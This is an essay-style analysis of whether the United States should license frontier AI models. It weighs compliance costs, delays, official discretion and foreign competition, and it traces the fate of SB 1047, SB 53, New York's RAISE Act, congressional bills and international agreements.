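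Postponed revenue is a crude measure of what society loses, because it leaves out what users would have done with the model and counts delayed sales as losses. But the calculation helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Those who consider such a pandemic a real possibility will accept long delays, while anyone expecting ordinary damage will object even to short ones.

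Licensing may also protect established companies. They can afford large compliance departments, and regulators will need their technical advice when writing the rules. But frontier training is already expensive. A run of 10^26 FLOP on chips like those in the earlier New York example takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million, so a $2 million application would add less than 2 percent to the cost.

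The answer is weaker if the threshold is lower. At 10^25 FLOP, a training run would cost about $14 million, and the application would add 14 percent. Developers can now train some frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a licensing law would probably need a lower threshold to stay useful, which would burden smaller companies more. A shorter application for developers well behind the frontier would help, though someone would have to decide who qualifies.

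### Official discretion and foreign rivals

A government that can refuse a model on safety grounds could also use that power to punish a company for other reasons. Amodei's list of costly decisions includes a clash with the Department of War. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without explaining its concern, so outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the only reason. The suspicion that it had another motive may be unfair.

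The June episode is an equally good argument for a licensing statute, which could require published standards, reasons for decisions, deadlines and court review. A statute would not remove the danger entirely, because a hostile official can delay an application without refusing it. Letting the applicant go to court after a fixed period would reduce that danger more than another promise of fairness would.

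Opponents also warn that American developers would be waiting for approval while foreign rivals moved ahead. How much they would lose depends on which activity needs approval. If each release must wait 60 days but the company can work on its next model in the meantime, every release comes 60 days later and the company's lead shrinks by 60 days in total. If each training run must wait 60 days after the previous one ends, a company that trains two generations a year loses 120 days every year. Developers could avoid most of that delay by applying while the earlier run is still going, provided the office didn't need that run's results first.

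Requiring a licence for market access would keep foreign competitors from undercutting local ones at home, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from overtaking them in research or military use. That part of the objection stands unless other governments accept similar limits.

### Disclosure as a first stage

Many people who doubt that governments are ready to license AI still want them to prepare to do so. On this view, disclosure laws come first because they give officials incident records, trained staff and some experience of which safety plans work. CSIS describes the American states as test beds whose experience should inform federal law.

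American drug law developed in roughly this order, starting with a 1906 act that mainly punished false labels. Congress passed a stronger law in 1938, a year after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, but it did not require approval until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If the first AI disaster is as bad as advocates of licensing fear, waiting for it before requiring licenses would allow the harm that licensing is meant to prevent.

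The middle view also assumes that disclosure laws collect what a licensing office would need, but New York's filing contains names and addresses, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Disclosure laws would prepare better for licensing if they made developers forecast a model's abilities before training and report the results afterwards. After a few dozen training runs, officials would know how far to trust such forecasts, and so whether it could be fair to refuse a license based on one. No existing law requires these forecasts, though New York's office might be able to require them by regulation.

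### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included a licensing system under an independent oversight body.

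The idea of a licensing law never advanced far enough for opponents to have to defeat it. Open-source developers and some researchers accused OpenAI of trying to shut out competitors. By May 2025 Altman had changed position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill that year replaced the licence with a mandatory testing programme, without requiring developers to pass the tests.

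### What California and New York gave up

SB 1047 came closer to becoming law. Senator Scott Wiener's original version, from February 2024, would have created a state office for frontier models and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and Wiener dropped the office and the perjury clause in August. He also narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

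The final bill would have barred a developer from releasing a large model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have chosen the safety tests themselves, so the ban was less strict than Stanford Law School suggests when it describes a ban on models that failed defined tests. Before training began, developers would also have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. CSIS notes that operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

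Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. SB 53 followed that direction. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the legislature passed and that other participants limited how strong it could be. That is the company's own account, but Anthropic did publicly support SB 53.

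New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that Governor Hochul raised concerns in a memo when she signed the act, and that she signed on condition that it be amended. The amendments removed the ban in March 2026.

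| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

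An earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill defined "deploy" broadly, to include a developer's own use of a model, apart from training and evaluation. A newcomer planning a training run large enough to make it a "large developer" would have had to write a safety plan and send the state a redacted copy before starting the run. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction. The amended law has neither the early filing requirement nor the power to seek injunctions.

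Hochul's condition was the immediate cause of these losses. Technology investors and trade groups had campaigned against the bill, and CSIS reports fierce opposition to the audits in particular. It is less clear who asked for the ban to be removed. Hochul signed eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, and matching California's text gave her a simple answer to complaints about a patchwork of rules.

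The two states gave up a legal standard for release that a court could enforce against a developer whose judgment was unreasonable. Neither bill required a licence, and a legislature that would not keep the release standard seems unlikely to choose a stricter rule without a new reason.

### The next Congress and the president

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, after campaigning partly against a lightly regulated AI industry. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the party's agenda on its first day in power. Wilkins describes the Sanders–Casar bill as effectively a permit system and says it is gaining support, but doubts whether moderate Democrats will back it.

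Even a united party could not pass a licensing bill alone, because the bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would require two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a licensing law needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

Trump is unlikely to sign a prior-approval law, though it is no longer unthinkable. CSIS reports that in May 2026 his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the White House was considering an order that would allow the release of models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June was voluntary and disclaimed licensing. An emergency stop power like the one in the FRONTIER Act looks more achievable, since that bill has sponsors from both parties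 and would give the power to Trump's own Commerce Secretary.

Supporters could also attach AI rules to the yearly defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. But members did so to protect military pay and programmes, and some of them might not vote for a bill that also required private AI companies to get a licence.

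The new majority's committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents without the president's approval. Those documents could include the White House's unpublished framework for testing models. Lorica expects that some AI proposals could become loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic primaries. A candidate who promised a licensing law during those primaries could not sign it before 2029.

### Companies and voters

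Anthropic has come closest among the large developers to supporting a power to block models, but its support is narrow. A draft bill it circulated in Congress leaked on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a short list of causes. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

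Under Anthropic's bill, the government, rather than the developer, would have to ask a court for permission. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this may make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing the bill could forestall stronger rules later. Mowshowitz judges the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic called the wording of the clause on state laws imprecise and promised to rewrite it, but that alone would not change who has to go to court.

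The Commerce Department's actions in June are a fair argument for involving a judge. But a court order takes time to obtain, and the draft would allow one only when disaster was close.

Other parts of the industry have funded opposition to strict AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Legislators who vote to require a licence can expect some of that money to help their opponents.

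Supporters of regulation can take some comfort from polls. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Both surveys are more than a year old, and neither included a choice between licensing and disclosure.

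Polling on SB 1047 is a reason not to read too much into such numbers. Polls conducted for the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, using a very different description of the bill, found more voters against it than for it. Broad support for "safety" may not last through an advertising campaign about lost jobs and Chinese competition.

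### What a treaty could change

The president's support matters even more for a treaty than for a statute, because Congress can override a veto but nobody can force a president to negotiate or ratify a treaty. A treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 2010, 71 senators approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Two years later, a convention on disability rights failed with 61 votes, although it would have required little change to American law, and a licensing treaty would require much more.

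International pressure is growing but remains vague. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The call is not binding, and a framework with independent oversight need not require licences.

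Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI, so the agreement cannot do much about the fear that one will overtake the other.

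A treaty that included both the United States and China could weaken Altman's 2025 argument. If Chinese developers also had to wait for approval, licensing would put American developers at much less of a disadvantage, and a senator could support it without seeming to give China the lead. The treaty could delay the duty to license until both countries had ratified. Congress could pass a licensing law that took effect on the same day and lapsed if China withdrew.

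Such conditions can keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, still have not. Naming only two countries would make the condition easier to meet, but either could then block the treaty by not ratifying it.

The reassurance a treaty offers also depends on inspection. If American officials thought that China could hide a large training run, they would still fear falling behind, and Chinese officials would have the same doubt about the United States. A treaty could address that fear with checks on data centres and chips. It would not supply a standard for judging whether a model is safe, protect small companies from the cost of applying, or stop an official from misusing the power to refuse a licence.
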